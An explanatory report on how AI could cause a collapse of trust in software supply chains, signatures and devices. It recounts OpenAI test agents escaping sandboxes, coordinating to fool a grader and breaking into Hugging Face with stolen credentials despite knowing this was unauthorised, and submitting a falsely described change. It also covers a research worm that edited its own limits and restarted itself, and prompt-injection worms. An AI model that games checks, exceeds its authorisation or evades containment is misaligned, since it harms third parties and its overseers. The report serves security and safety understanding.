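# How a catastrophic failure of AI research and development could break trust in the internet, open-source code and everyday devices

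## What the crash would be, and how people decide what to trust online

People install software, open websites and read messages from strangers every day, mostly without harm, because phones, browsers and companies have ways to separate the genuine from the hostile. A crash is a sudden, widespread loss of people's ability to tell trustworthy software, websites and accounts from hostile ones, caused by AI that is out of control or misused.

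Most software could still be harmless during a crash, but nobody could tell which. If a company knows that a few of its 200 laptops carry malicious software but not which ones, it can't safely run payroll on any of them, even though it would lose only those few if it could identify them. A crash would put banks, hospitals and households in that position at the same time.

In the news, "AI crash" usually means a fall in the share prices of AI companies. That costs investors money but leaves the security checks on people's phones working as before. An ordinary outage is also different from the crash this report covers. GitHub, where much of the world's software is written and stored, stalled for more than seven hours on 17 August 2026, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *一个月73.8亿次提交！GitHub被AI代码挤爆，增配400万核还不够* (2026). Programmers couldn't send in their work, but they had no new reason to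 doubt the code already there. Sometimes an outage protects trust. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that vouches for the identity of websites, learned of a possible problem with one of its own certificates on 8 May 2026 and stopped issuing new ones for nearly two and a half hours, according to VPNCentral's *Let's Encrypt Restores Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Incident* (2026). The certificates that websites already had were unaffected.

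Predicting an AI takeover or human extinction is a much larger claim than predicting a crash, in which people still own the machines, run the governments and can repair things with enough effort. A takeover and a crash could overlap, since an AI system trying to seize control might well begin by breaking into computers, but a crash requires no such aim. In 2018, Joelle Jenny described a similar scenario in the World Economic Forum's *AI weeds*, in which programs that copy, hide and modify themselves spread until they clog the world's memory and bandwidth, though nobody meant harm. Jenny wrote that such weeds "will not bring the world to an end". Everyone would notice the weeds because computers would slow down or keep restarting, whereas computers might run at their usual speed in a crash.

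### Credentials, signatures and certificates

The simplest way to prove who you are online is with a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a given user or system. A credential works for anyone who has it, so a thief who copies a programmer's token can do whatever the programmer can do, and the website treats this as a normal login.

A digital signature is stronger, because the signer never hands over the secret. The signer has two matching keys, one secret and one public, and anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the secret key. For an example with small numbers, suppose a publisher's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and its secret key is 7. A standard procedure first reduces the file to a short number called a fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters even a comma. Suppose the fingerprint is 5.

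- To sign, the publisher computes 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14. That 14 is the signature, and it travels with the file.
- To check, a phone works out the fingerprint of the file for itself and gets 5. Then it computes 14³ = 2,744, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is also 5. The numbers match, so the phone accepts the file.
- If somebody altered the file on the way, its fingerprint might now be 6. The signature still leads to 5, and the phone rejects the file.

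Forging a signature for the altered file requires the secret number, 7. In this example, anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and calculate the 7 from those two factors. The keys that Google generates for Android apps are 4,096 binary digits long, according to Google's *Use Play App Signing*, so the number in place of 33 has more than 1,200 decimal digits. Nobody has published a practical way to find the two factors of such a number on today's computers. Real schemes also use much longer fingerprints and some padding.

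An attacker could sign a hostile file and supply the matching public key, and the signature would pass the check, so the phone or browser also needs to know whose key it has. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a given website or publisher. Companies and non-profits called certificate authorities sign the certificates for websites after checking that the applicant controls the web address, and every browser comes with a list of authorities it accepts. APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) recalls that certificates from one authority, DigiNotar, went to parties with no connection to the websites named in them, which let attackers place themselves between users and services such as Gmail. Browsers accepted these certificates because the signatures on them were valid.

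### From a maintainer's laptop to a phone

In an invented example, a programmer named Mira maintains a tiny piece of open-source code that turns "2026-12-05" into "5 December 2026". As its maintainer, she has the right to change it and publish it. A bank uses the code in its phone app.

Mira fixes a mistake and sends the new version to the source repository, the place on GitHub that holds the code and the history of its changes. GitHub checks only her credential, so at this point the only reason to trust the change is that it came from her account. Larger projects have a second person read each change first, but Mira works alone. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software on its way from author to user, lists known attacks at each stage. Its example here is SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project where a contractor with access to the repository slipped in a change that redirected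 money to the contractor. A second reader could have caught it.

From then on, people rely on GitHub's record of which account changed what, and when. People trust open source largely because anyone can read the code, but that trust also depends on the server that hosts it. Attackers once got into the server that the makers of the programming language PHP ran for their own code, and added two malicious changes to the code.

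Next a build system, the automated machinery that turns source code into something people can install, fetches Mira's code and produces a package. GitHub warned in *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) that trust in source code does not carry over to the published package, because attackers seldom touch the source. More often they steal a maintainer's credentials and publish a malicious version directly. The remedy is a provenance record, a signed statement of which source code and which build system produced a package. SLSA grades these records. At level 1 a record only has to exist, and forging one is trivial. At level 2 a hosted build system has to sign it. At level 3 that system must also keep its signing key out of reach of the build steps that users write, and stop one build from influencing another. In the well-known SolarWinds attack, attackers planted a program in the build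 system that added malicious behaviour during each build, so reading the source code would not have revealed it.

The package then goes to a package registry, a public store of ready-made code that other programs fetch. Mira uses npm, the main registry for the JavaScript language. It checks that the upload comes from an authorised account and signs the package. Any provenance record also goes into a public ledger that is hard to alter unnoticed. Maven Central, the equivalent for Java, has stricter entry rules in some respects. Under Apache Maven's *Guide to uploading artifacts to the Central Repository*, publishers must sign packages with their own key and follow naming rules linked to ownership of a web domain, and the registry never changes a release once it is out. Apache Maven says people who download packages "should verify" those signatures, but the check is left to them. The software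 company Vaadin explains that publishers can also get a verified name without a domain, by logging in with a GitHub account.

The bank's programmers list Mira's package as a dependency, a piece of other people's code that their app needs in order to work. Their build system downloads it, along with everything it depends on. The system can check the registry's signature, and the provenance record if one exists. npm's *Generating provenance statements* shows a sample result for a project with 1,267 packages, all of which had valid registry signatures and 74 of which had valid provenance records. These figures are an illustration from a manual, not survey data, but projects of that size are ordinary. Hardly anyone reads the code in 1,267 packages. In *Y2K 2.0*, the technologist Anil Dash (2026) writes that tens of millions of developers assume someone else who uses the code has probably checked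 it.

That assumption is fragile, because a crash can happen even if few packages are bad. Suppose one package in a thousand were hostile and no check could identify them. If they were scattered at random, a project with 1,267 packages would have about a 72% chance (1 − 0.999¹²⁶⁷) of containing at least one.

The bank now signs its finished app with what Google calls an upload key and sends it to Google Play, the app store. Google uses that key to confirm that the app comes from the bank, then uses a different key, which Google holds, to sign the version that phones will receive. Google's *How app updates work* explains that an Android phone checks that the update has the same application ID as the installed app, the same signing certificate (or a valid proof that the owner has changed it) and a version number at least as high. According to the Android Open Source Project, the signature covers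 the whole file, so any modification breaks it. The project also says that Android doesn't consult a certificate authority for apps, so developers can create their own certificates without anyone's permission. The phone therefore confirms that an update comes from the same signer as last time, but not who that signer is.

If all is well, Google Play can install the update automatically, depending on the owner's settings. Mira's fix is now running on the phones of people who have never heard of her. Security experts want updates to work this way because it is the fastest way to deliver a patch, a change that removes a flaw, but any other update with the right signature, including a harmful one, would spread just as fast.

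### A valid signature on a hostile file

Nearly all of the checks on that path show who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since. According to npm's documentation, a provenance record "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code". App stores and security companies scan separately for malicious behaviour, but their scans can miss it.

Two cases at OpenAI in the spring of 2026 show how the path fails in practice, even at a competent company. In the first, attackers published a malicious version of Axios, a widely used package, on 31 March. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated process that helped to sign the company's Mac apps downloaded and ran it. That process had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT's desktop app and three other products. OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably did not get the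 certificate, but replaced it anyway because a thief could have used it to pass off any program as OpenAI's. Mac users had until 8 May to update their apps.

The second attack came three days after that deadline. According to the security company CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of tools for building websites. One of the packages had more than 12.7 million downloads a week. The attackers used TanStack's own release system, so the malicious versions carried valid provenance records, which accurately identified where they had been built. This was the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance. The malicious code reached two OpenAI employees' devices, and the affected repositories contained signing certificates. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain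 attack* (2026) announced a second round of replacements, this time with keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps. The company had been introducing stricter controls since the Axios attack, but those two devices did not have them yet.

OpenAI found no sign that anyone misused its certificates or altered its software, and in both cases the repair went smoothly. The repair relied on OpenAI knowing which certificates to replace, Apple being able to block new software signed with the old ones, and users being able to get the new apps from a source they still trusted, either inside the app or on OpenAI's website. In a crash, thousands of publishers might need to replace their certificates in the same week without knowing which keys the attackers had, and their users would have to decide whether the message telling them to update was real.

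### Why so few organisations vouch for so much

Mira's story involves only a few companies. Microsoft owns both GitHub and npm. To get a provenance record on npm, she has to use a supported build service, and npm names two, GitHub's and that of its competitor GitLab. If she picks GitHub's, Microsoft stores her source code, builds her package, distributes it and vouches for each step. Google then runs the store, holds the final signing key and makes the phone's operating system. Much of the rest of the internet runs on computers rented from a handful of cloud companies.

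*GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that developers had pushed code to GitHub 17.9 billion times this year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) counts 9.8 trillion downloads in 2025 from four registries: Maven Central, npm, PyPI (for Python) and NuGet (for Microsoft's .NET). That is about 1,200 for every person alive, though redundant downloads by machines inflate the count. In January, 60.7% of all websites used certificates from Let's Encrypt, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026).

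Part of this concentration is deliberate, for good reasons. SLSA recommends trusting a small number of platforms and checking automatically that each package came from one of them. Securing a platform is slow, expensive work for experts, but checking a signature takes almost no effort. The alternative is to trust many thousands of developers, any of whom might make a mistake, lose a password or turn malicious. Google's arrangement has a similar logic. A developer who loses an upload key can ask Google for a new one, but one who manages the final signing key alone and loses it can't reset it.

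But a failure at one of these platforms affects nearly everyone, and an attacker who gets in can issue valid signatures and records. SLSA states that there is "no choice but to trust some platforms". Trusting them has been sensible for most of the past two decades, because breaking into a well-defended platform took rare skill and a lot of time.

### Where the scenarios begin

The scenarios assume that AI changes the terms of that bet, and they start in one of three ways.

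Some begin with AI agents, models that act through tools such as a command line or a web browser, doing things their developers did not intend. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents also already work inside the path that Mira's code takes. According to Constantin, they start 40% of the pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) on GitHub. An agent that went wrong there might not have to break in, because somebody would already have given it credentials.

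In others, people misuse a strong model after thieves have stolen it or its maker has released it openly. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run, so its maker cannot switch it off, and much the same is true of a stolen model. Criminals mostly gain cheap labour. Dash points out that attackers used to aim the same attack at everybody, and that AI now lets them tailor attacks to the software and habits of each company or person. AI also makes it easier for intruders to wait. Dash expects them to stay hidden in many systems without using their access right away, which is likely to leave people unsure what is safe.

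The last group requires only that research go faster than repairs, with no rogue agent or thief at the start. In the past, people who found a serious flaw usually told the software's makers privately, waited for a patch and then announced the flaw. Dash argues that this routine is already breaking down because AI finds flaws too quickly, and that millions of apps and devices will never get their patches. A discovery about encryption, of the kind AI systems have begun to make, could be worse because it might undermine the signatures themselves. Google has started to prepare for one such danger, future quantum computers. New apps on Google Play get an additional signature meant to resist them, but only phones with Android 17 or later check it. Older phones still rely on the old signature alone, so they would accept a hostile update as genuine if someone learned to forge that signature.

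## AI agents that break into computers and copy themselves

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, without being asked to. In its technical report, OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. The incident is unusually well documented because OpenAI let outside researchers read what the agents had written.

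Those agents never copied themselves. Their models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so OpenAI could stop the agents by shutting down its own tests. A worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help, is harder to stop. In June, a Toronto-led team had published an experiment with a worm that uses an AI model to plan its attacks and can run that model on the machines it takes over.

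### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives the agent a target program and identifies one flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag, which proves that the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing such work, to measure the most they could do. It ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated environments without direct internet access.

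Many of the tasks seem to have no solution. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among them. The sandboxes also had a weak point. Agents need ready-made code for much of their work, so OpenAI gave them an internal store that fetched packages from the internet. Many agents shared a single credential for the store, and each could see what the others left there.

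The notes began in May, during training. One agent couldn't reach a protein database it needed, so it left a message in the store asking whoever had the file to upload it. Other agents found the message and wrote their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. A month later, agents working on ExploitGym made themselves administrators of the store, and on 4 July they used it so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, blocked the weak points it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

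A new message board appeared the next day. The fullest account of it is in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI with the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts (records of what each agent wrote and did).

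They traced the main board to one agent whose task was impossible, because the flaw it had to use could never reveal the flag. The agent noticed that it could create folders in the store and that other agents could read their names, so it wrote a request for help as a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One of them acted as coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments.

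### What they reached

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials left in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private files when they processed it. That afternoon, another agent got the servers to run its commands. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator access in several groups of servers.

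By 13 July, when Hugging Face locked them out, the agents had run code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets for its live website and had downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part. The attack was already fading before the lockout because many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators don't know why they stopped.

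People download models from Hugging Face much as programmers download packages, so the main concern for the public was whether the agents had altered anything it uses. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted apps. The agents did change one private source repository and propose the change for inclusion, with a false description that made it sound harmless. Nobody accepted the change, and it reached no release. The agents had no use for a sabotaged model, but an attacker who wanted one would have found the same access useful.

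### Why OpenAI took so long to notice

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff didn't notice the agents' message board for weeks. But OpenAI's own timeline shows that some staff saw the warning signs early and the tests continued anyway.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package store | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access |
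| 26–27 June | Agents become administrators of the store | Staff on call trace an alert to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The store fails under the agents' traffic | Responders take it offline, but the people in charge don't grasp what the message board means |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces that AI agents attacked it | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the attack affected its own data |
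| 19–20 July | Agents take control of some of OpenAI's own cloud systems | An alert leads staff to stop the tests, and they link their agents to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI tells the public |

For nine days after the first server was compromised, nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face knew it was dealing with AI agents but not whose they were. The two companies realized their cases were connected when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

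Cleaning up took longer. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories in the store that the agents had used for messages, and began rebuilding a whole group of servers. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key and some code that earlier agents had left in the store. They used these to issue themselves new administrator credentials, which an intruder with the signing key can do even after old credentials are revoked.

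Another agent got the store to keep the agent's software under the name of a trusted program, so anyone who asked for that program could have received the agent's version instead. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone did, but this kind of substitution would leave people unable to trust familiar names during a crash.

### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. They could have submitted these for full marks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the automatic grader would check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI's version did not have, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

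Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. They found that 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. The main motive seemed to be the grader for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI puts more weight on stealing solutions, but an agent that copied another's attempt might have had either motive. Wijk and colleagues sorted the motives into seven kinds, and harming Hugging Face was not among them.

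The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised that the attack was not allowed. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Among the few that held back, one refused to take part, and another had a key that could delete Hugging Face's machines but chose not to delete them for ethical reasons, though it kept using other stolen credentials.

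OpenAI traces some of this to training. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received a reward. Rewards like that teach a model to look for ways around whatever blocks it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model that led the attack.

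That model accounted for about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and never meant to release it. OpenAI reports that, in a test it designed afterwards, models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. This is only partly reassuring, because about seven attackers out of 700 would have remained if their number had fallen in proportion, and a single agent both found the first working credentials and devised the first way into the servers.

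The finding about motives also needs some caution. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and say they could not rule out deliberate deception.

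### Other cases

In September, outside researchers called the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents had written the posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents were sharing tips on cheating in their tests. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode, but argued that it resembled cases already public and that the industry has no standard for reporting such cases, Fortune (2026) reported. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported traces of similar agents on 12 more websites.

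The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own records. It found edits that broke its rules on bots, attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites, and failed attempts to misuse a public note-taking service in the same way, according to Greig (2026) in *Wikimedia Foundation*. None of the edits was on a page that ordinary readers would see, and the foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) notes that the foundation only "believes" the agents were OpenAI's. The foundation also said the agents' traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. RIA Novosti's *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Russian state news agency it had so far found no evidence of this.

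In a more sensitive case, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government didn't hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, as Fortune reported that month.

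Meta has disclosed a case too, in which a testing error gave one of its models internet access and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company, Scientific American reported. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that people have lumped these incidents together although they involved different failures. OpenAI's agents escaped on their own, whereas Meta's model got out because of the testers' mistake. More careful setup would therefore have stopped Meta's model but might not have stopped OpenAI's.

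### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face got the idea from posts on the message board. OpenAI lists such posts among the causes of the incident, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence.

An AI model takes in its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it may obey a command that an attacker has hidden in an email or a web page. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the hidden command also tells the model to pass the text on, the text becomes a worm. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built to spread between AI email assistants. An assistant that looks up old emails before writing a reply finds the hostile one, follows its instructions and includes its text in the reply. The recipient's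 assistant may then store that text and do the same.

A worm that spreads as text between AI assistants doesn't install any software, so updating the computer doesn't remove it. But it can spread only where assistants read and send messages, and whoever runs the assistants can filter the text or turn the assistants off.

Agents on OpenAI's message board had trouble knowing whom to believe. Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent accidentally posted as another and set off an action that nobody had wanted. Some agents responded by adding digital signatures to their messages. At least 19 published a public key that day, and together they sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent then acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

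### A worm that plans its own attacks

Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks. In 2017, WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. It spread through a vulnerability for which a patch had existed for months, and any machine with the patch was safe from that route. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, wanted to know whether a worm could analyze each machine it reached and devise an attack for it.

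The researchers built a small company network out of 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and cut it off from the internet. It included Linux and Windows machines and simulated devices such as a printer, a camera and an industrial sensor. Each had at least one real-world type of weakness, such as outdated software, a default password or a badly configured service. They started the worm on one extra machine and gave it no information about the network.

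The worm consists of an AI model and a program that guides it. The model is an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Small models lose track of long tasks, so the program splits each attack into stages: find a machine, look for a weakness, get in, gain administrator rights, install a copy. The program gives the model only the information needed for each stage and makes it drop an approach that keeps failing. The researchers have withheld the details that would help someone rebuild the worm.

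They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm:

- correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities
- gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines
- installed a working copy of itself on 20.4 machines
- reached 5.1 generations, where a machine infected from the starting point is generation one, a machine infected from there is generation two, and so on.

Only 44% of attempts gained administrator rights. The rest failed mostly because the model chose a sensible attack but made mistakes in the code. One machine had the vulnerability that WannaCry used, and the AI worm broke into it in just 8 of 30 attempts. But copies that failed could try again, and other copies could try a different approach on the same machine. The worm had its lowest success rate on a machine that it broke into once in 54 attempts.

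The worm could also exploit vulnerabilities that were not in the model's training data. On three machines, the team planted vulnerabilities that became public in April and May 2026 and gave the worm access to published information about them. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching therefore protects less against this worm than it did against WannaCry. A patch still fixes one vulnerability, but the worm can look for another on the same machine, and its makers can keep giving it information about new ones.

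### Stolen computing power and the missing off switch

Running an AI model costs money. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days, mainly to have AI agents read transcripts. An attacker who paid to run a worm's model would face a growing bill as the worm spread. The Toronto worm avoids this by taking over machines with GPUs and running its model on them. Copies on weaker devices, such as cameras and printers, send requests to a copy that can run the model. Each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the victims pay for the electricity and hardware. The attacker therefore has no financial reason to leave unimportant targets alone.

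No company can switch the worm off, because it runs on an open-weight model and never has to contact the model's maker. An agent that uses a commercial model needs an account, and the provider can watch the account, refuse dangerous requests or close it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went further and stopped running the main model altogether and locked its files away. Guan and colleagues deliberately kept the worm from using stolen accounts for commercial models, to show that it could work without them.

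Defenders can still clean infected machines one by one, but they have to find every copy. In one run, the researchers mistakenly packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm, which found the passwords and spread unusually fast. After 80 hours they stopped the worm by hand but missed one copy, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again. They left this run out of their averages.

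The limits built into the worm were also unreliable. The researchers had given it a list of machines to avoid and a check meant to keep it from running outside their laboratory. Copies sometimes edited the list. When a fault in the check stopped some new copies from starting, older copies deleted the check without being instructed to. In two runs, the worm also arranged for a computer to restart it after someone had shut it down. Controls outside the simulated machines contained the worm because it couldn't reach them.

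### The reproduction number

Whether a worm spreads widely or dies out depends largely on its reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new infections that each infected machine causes. The measure comes from the study of epidemics. If R is above 1, each generation of infections is larger than the last, while if R is below 1, the outbreak shrinks and ends by itself.

The Toronto results suggest that R was roughly 1.5. The worm held about 21 machines after five generations, counting the one it started from. If each infected machine infected 1.5 others on average, the generations would have 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4, 5.1 and 7.6 machines, which adds up to about 21.

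If R stayed at 1.5 in a large network, the thirtieth generation alone would contain about 190,000 machines (1.5³⁰). At five generations a week, the worm would reach that generation in six weeks. If R were 0.9, one infected machine would lead to about ten infections in total, including itself, however long the worm ran.

But 1.5 is a crude average, and there are good reasons not to apply it to the internet. The network was small, so the worm ran out of easy targets. By the end, 21 machines had caused 20 infections, an average of just under one each, which is unavoidable when a worm has no targets left. Guan and colleagues also report that growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, whereas a steady R of 1.5 with generations of equal length would have made it accelerate.

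The estimate does show that defenders could stop a worm's growth without protecting every machine. If R is 1.5 and a third of the possible targets become immune, each infected machine infects only one other on average. One patch made a machine immune to WannaCry, but making it immune to a worm that looks for any weakness would mean fixing every weakness the worm is able to exploit, which is much more work per machine.

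### What holds such a worm back

Every machine in the experiment was vulnerable, and none had antivirus software or anyone watching. The worm gained control in 44% of attempts, and 88% of those takeovers led to a working copy, so about 39% of attempts produced a new infection. If only one machine in 20 had a weakness the worm could use, a copy would have to try about 50 machines, on average, to infect one.

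The worm made about 1,000 attempts over the 15 weeks of experiments, with perhaps ten copies running at a time. That is very roughly one attempt per copy per day. At that pace, each copy would have to survive about seven weeks just to replace itself, or less if the worm learned to skip well-protected machines quickly. Still, seven weeks is a long time to go unnoticed for a worm that scans its neighbours, reuses passwords and doesn't try to hide. A criminal would give the worm ways to hide, which the researchers chose not to do.

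Many companies also divide their networks so that a receptionist's computer can't contact the payroll server directly. In the test network, every machine could contact every other. Even so, the worm took about five days to infect half the machines, because it queried its model hundreds of times for each target.

Computing power is a tighter limit than the paper's summary suggests. In the 15 main runs, all the worm's copies shared 30 GPUs outside the network, two for each run, so the worm didn't depend on stolen ones. The researchers did this to save equipment. They tested the theft separately on machines with real GPUs, giving the worm administrator access at the start. It got its model running and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts. Each part of the cycle worked, but no single experiment ran the whole cycle from beginning to end.

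Two GPUs supported about 20 copies, so a worm in the wild would need roughly one suitable GPU for every ten infected machines to spread at the same pace. The model needs a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, far more than a normal laptop or phone has. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia has shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them with enough memory. A worm that got into cloud companies and universities would have access to plenty of these GPUs, but one confined to homes and small offices would soon have too little computing power to continue.

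Earlier tests had shown AI agents copying their own code or model files to new computers, but not breaking into varied machines to do it. The Toronto experiment showed this with a small model and mostly well-known weaknesses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far more skilled and found previously unknown vulnerabilities, but models as large as theirs need too much computing power for a worm to carry. For now, a worm's maker has to choose between a skilled model and a portable one. That tradeoff is shrinking as small models improve, and Guan and colleagues expect better models to make fewer of the coding mistakes that caused most of their worm's failed attacks.

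## Software flaws found faster than they can be repaired

The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the worm in the Toronto experiment both got in through weaknesses in software and its settings. Every large program has vulnerabilities, and the usual defence is to repair them before many attackers know about them. This was workable when experts needed a lot of time to find a serious vulnerability. AI models now find thousands of vulnerabilities, but people still have to check the findings, approve the repairs and install them.

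### From discovery to installation

Billions of devices use the open-source code wolfSSL to make secure connections. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a vulnerability in it and built a working attack that used it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the attack would have let someone forge certificates and make a fake bank website look genuine. wolfSSL now has a patch.

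Removing a vulnerability like this from people's devices takes five steps:

1. Somebody finds it. AI has sped up this step the most.
2. The finder checks that it is real and reports it privately to the maintainer. When Anthropic reviews a finding in full, the company or one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, reassesses how serious it is, looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report. But some maintainers ask for findings without this review, and by late May Anthropic had sent out 1,129 unreviewed ones, about 70% of its reports to open-source projects.
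3. The maintainer writes a patch. For the serious vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview finds, this takes two weeks on average.
4. The maintainer releases a new version. Other projects that have the code as a dependency may then have to release new versions of their own.
5. People install the update.

By convention, the finder of a flaw publishes the details 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after the patch if the maintainer finishes one sooner. The delay gives people time to update. But anyone can learn something about the flaw from the patch itself by comparing the old code with the new. The Toronto worm, which attacked machines using published information about new vulnerabilities, showed that even a small model can use such clues.

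### What Mythos Preview changed

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't release it to the public because it considered the model too dangerous in the wrong hands. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that make or maintain important software, so they could repair their own code first. Within a month they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical, the two most severe grades. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

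Some experts were unimpressed. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence, treating finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it as separate skills, and reached a different conclusion about each.

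Anthropic was right about exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The uncertainty range is 3 to 13 months ahead.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is weaker. In April, 21 large organisations published 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 level, and in May they published 262% more. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so these organisations were also searching much harder. The security startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability that earlier AI tools had missed.

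Schneier may therefore be partly right about discovery. If so, cheaper and more widely available models can find many of the same vulnerabilities, which is not reassuring. Skill at writing exploits also helps with discovery, because a working exploit proves that a suspected vulnerability is real, so a person doesn't have to check.

### A backlog that grows every week

If finders report F vulnerabilities a week and maintainers repair R, the backlog grows by F − R each week. We can estimate both numbers from the running totals Anthropic publishes for its reports to open-source projects. Coopersmith (2026) posted the May totals to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published new totals in November.

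| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reports | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 149 vulnerabilities a week and maintainers patched about 23, so the backlog grew by about 126 a week. If Anthropic had stopped reporting in November, maintainers working at the same pace would have needed nearly four years to clear it.

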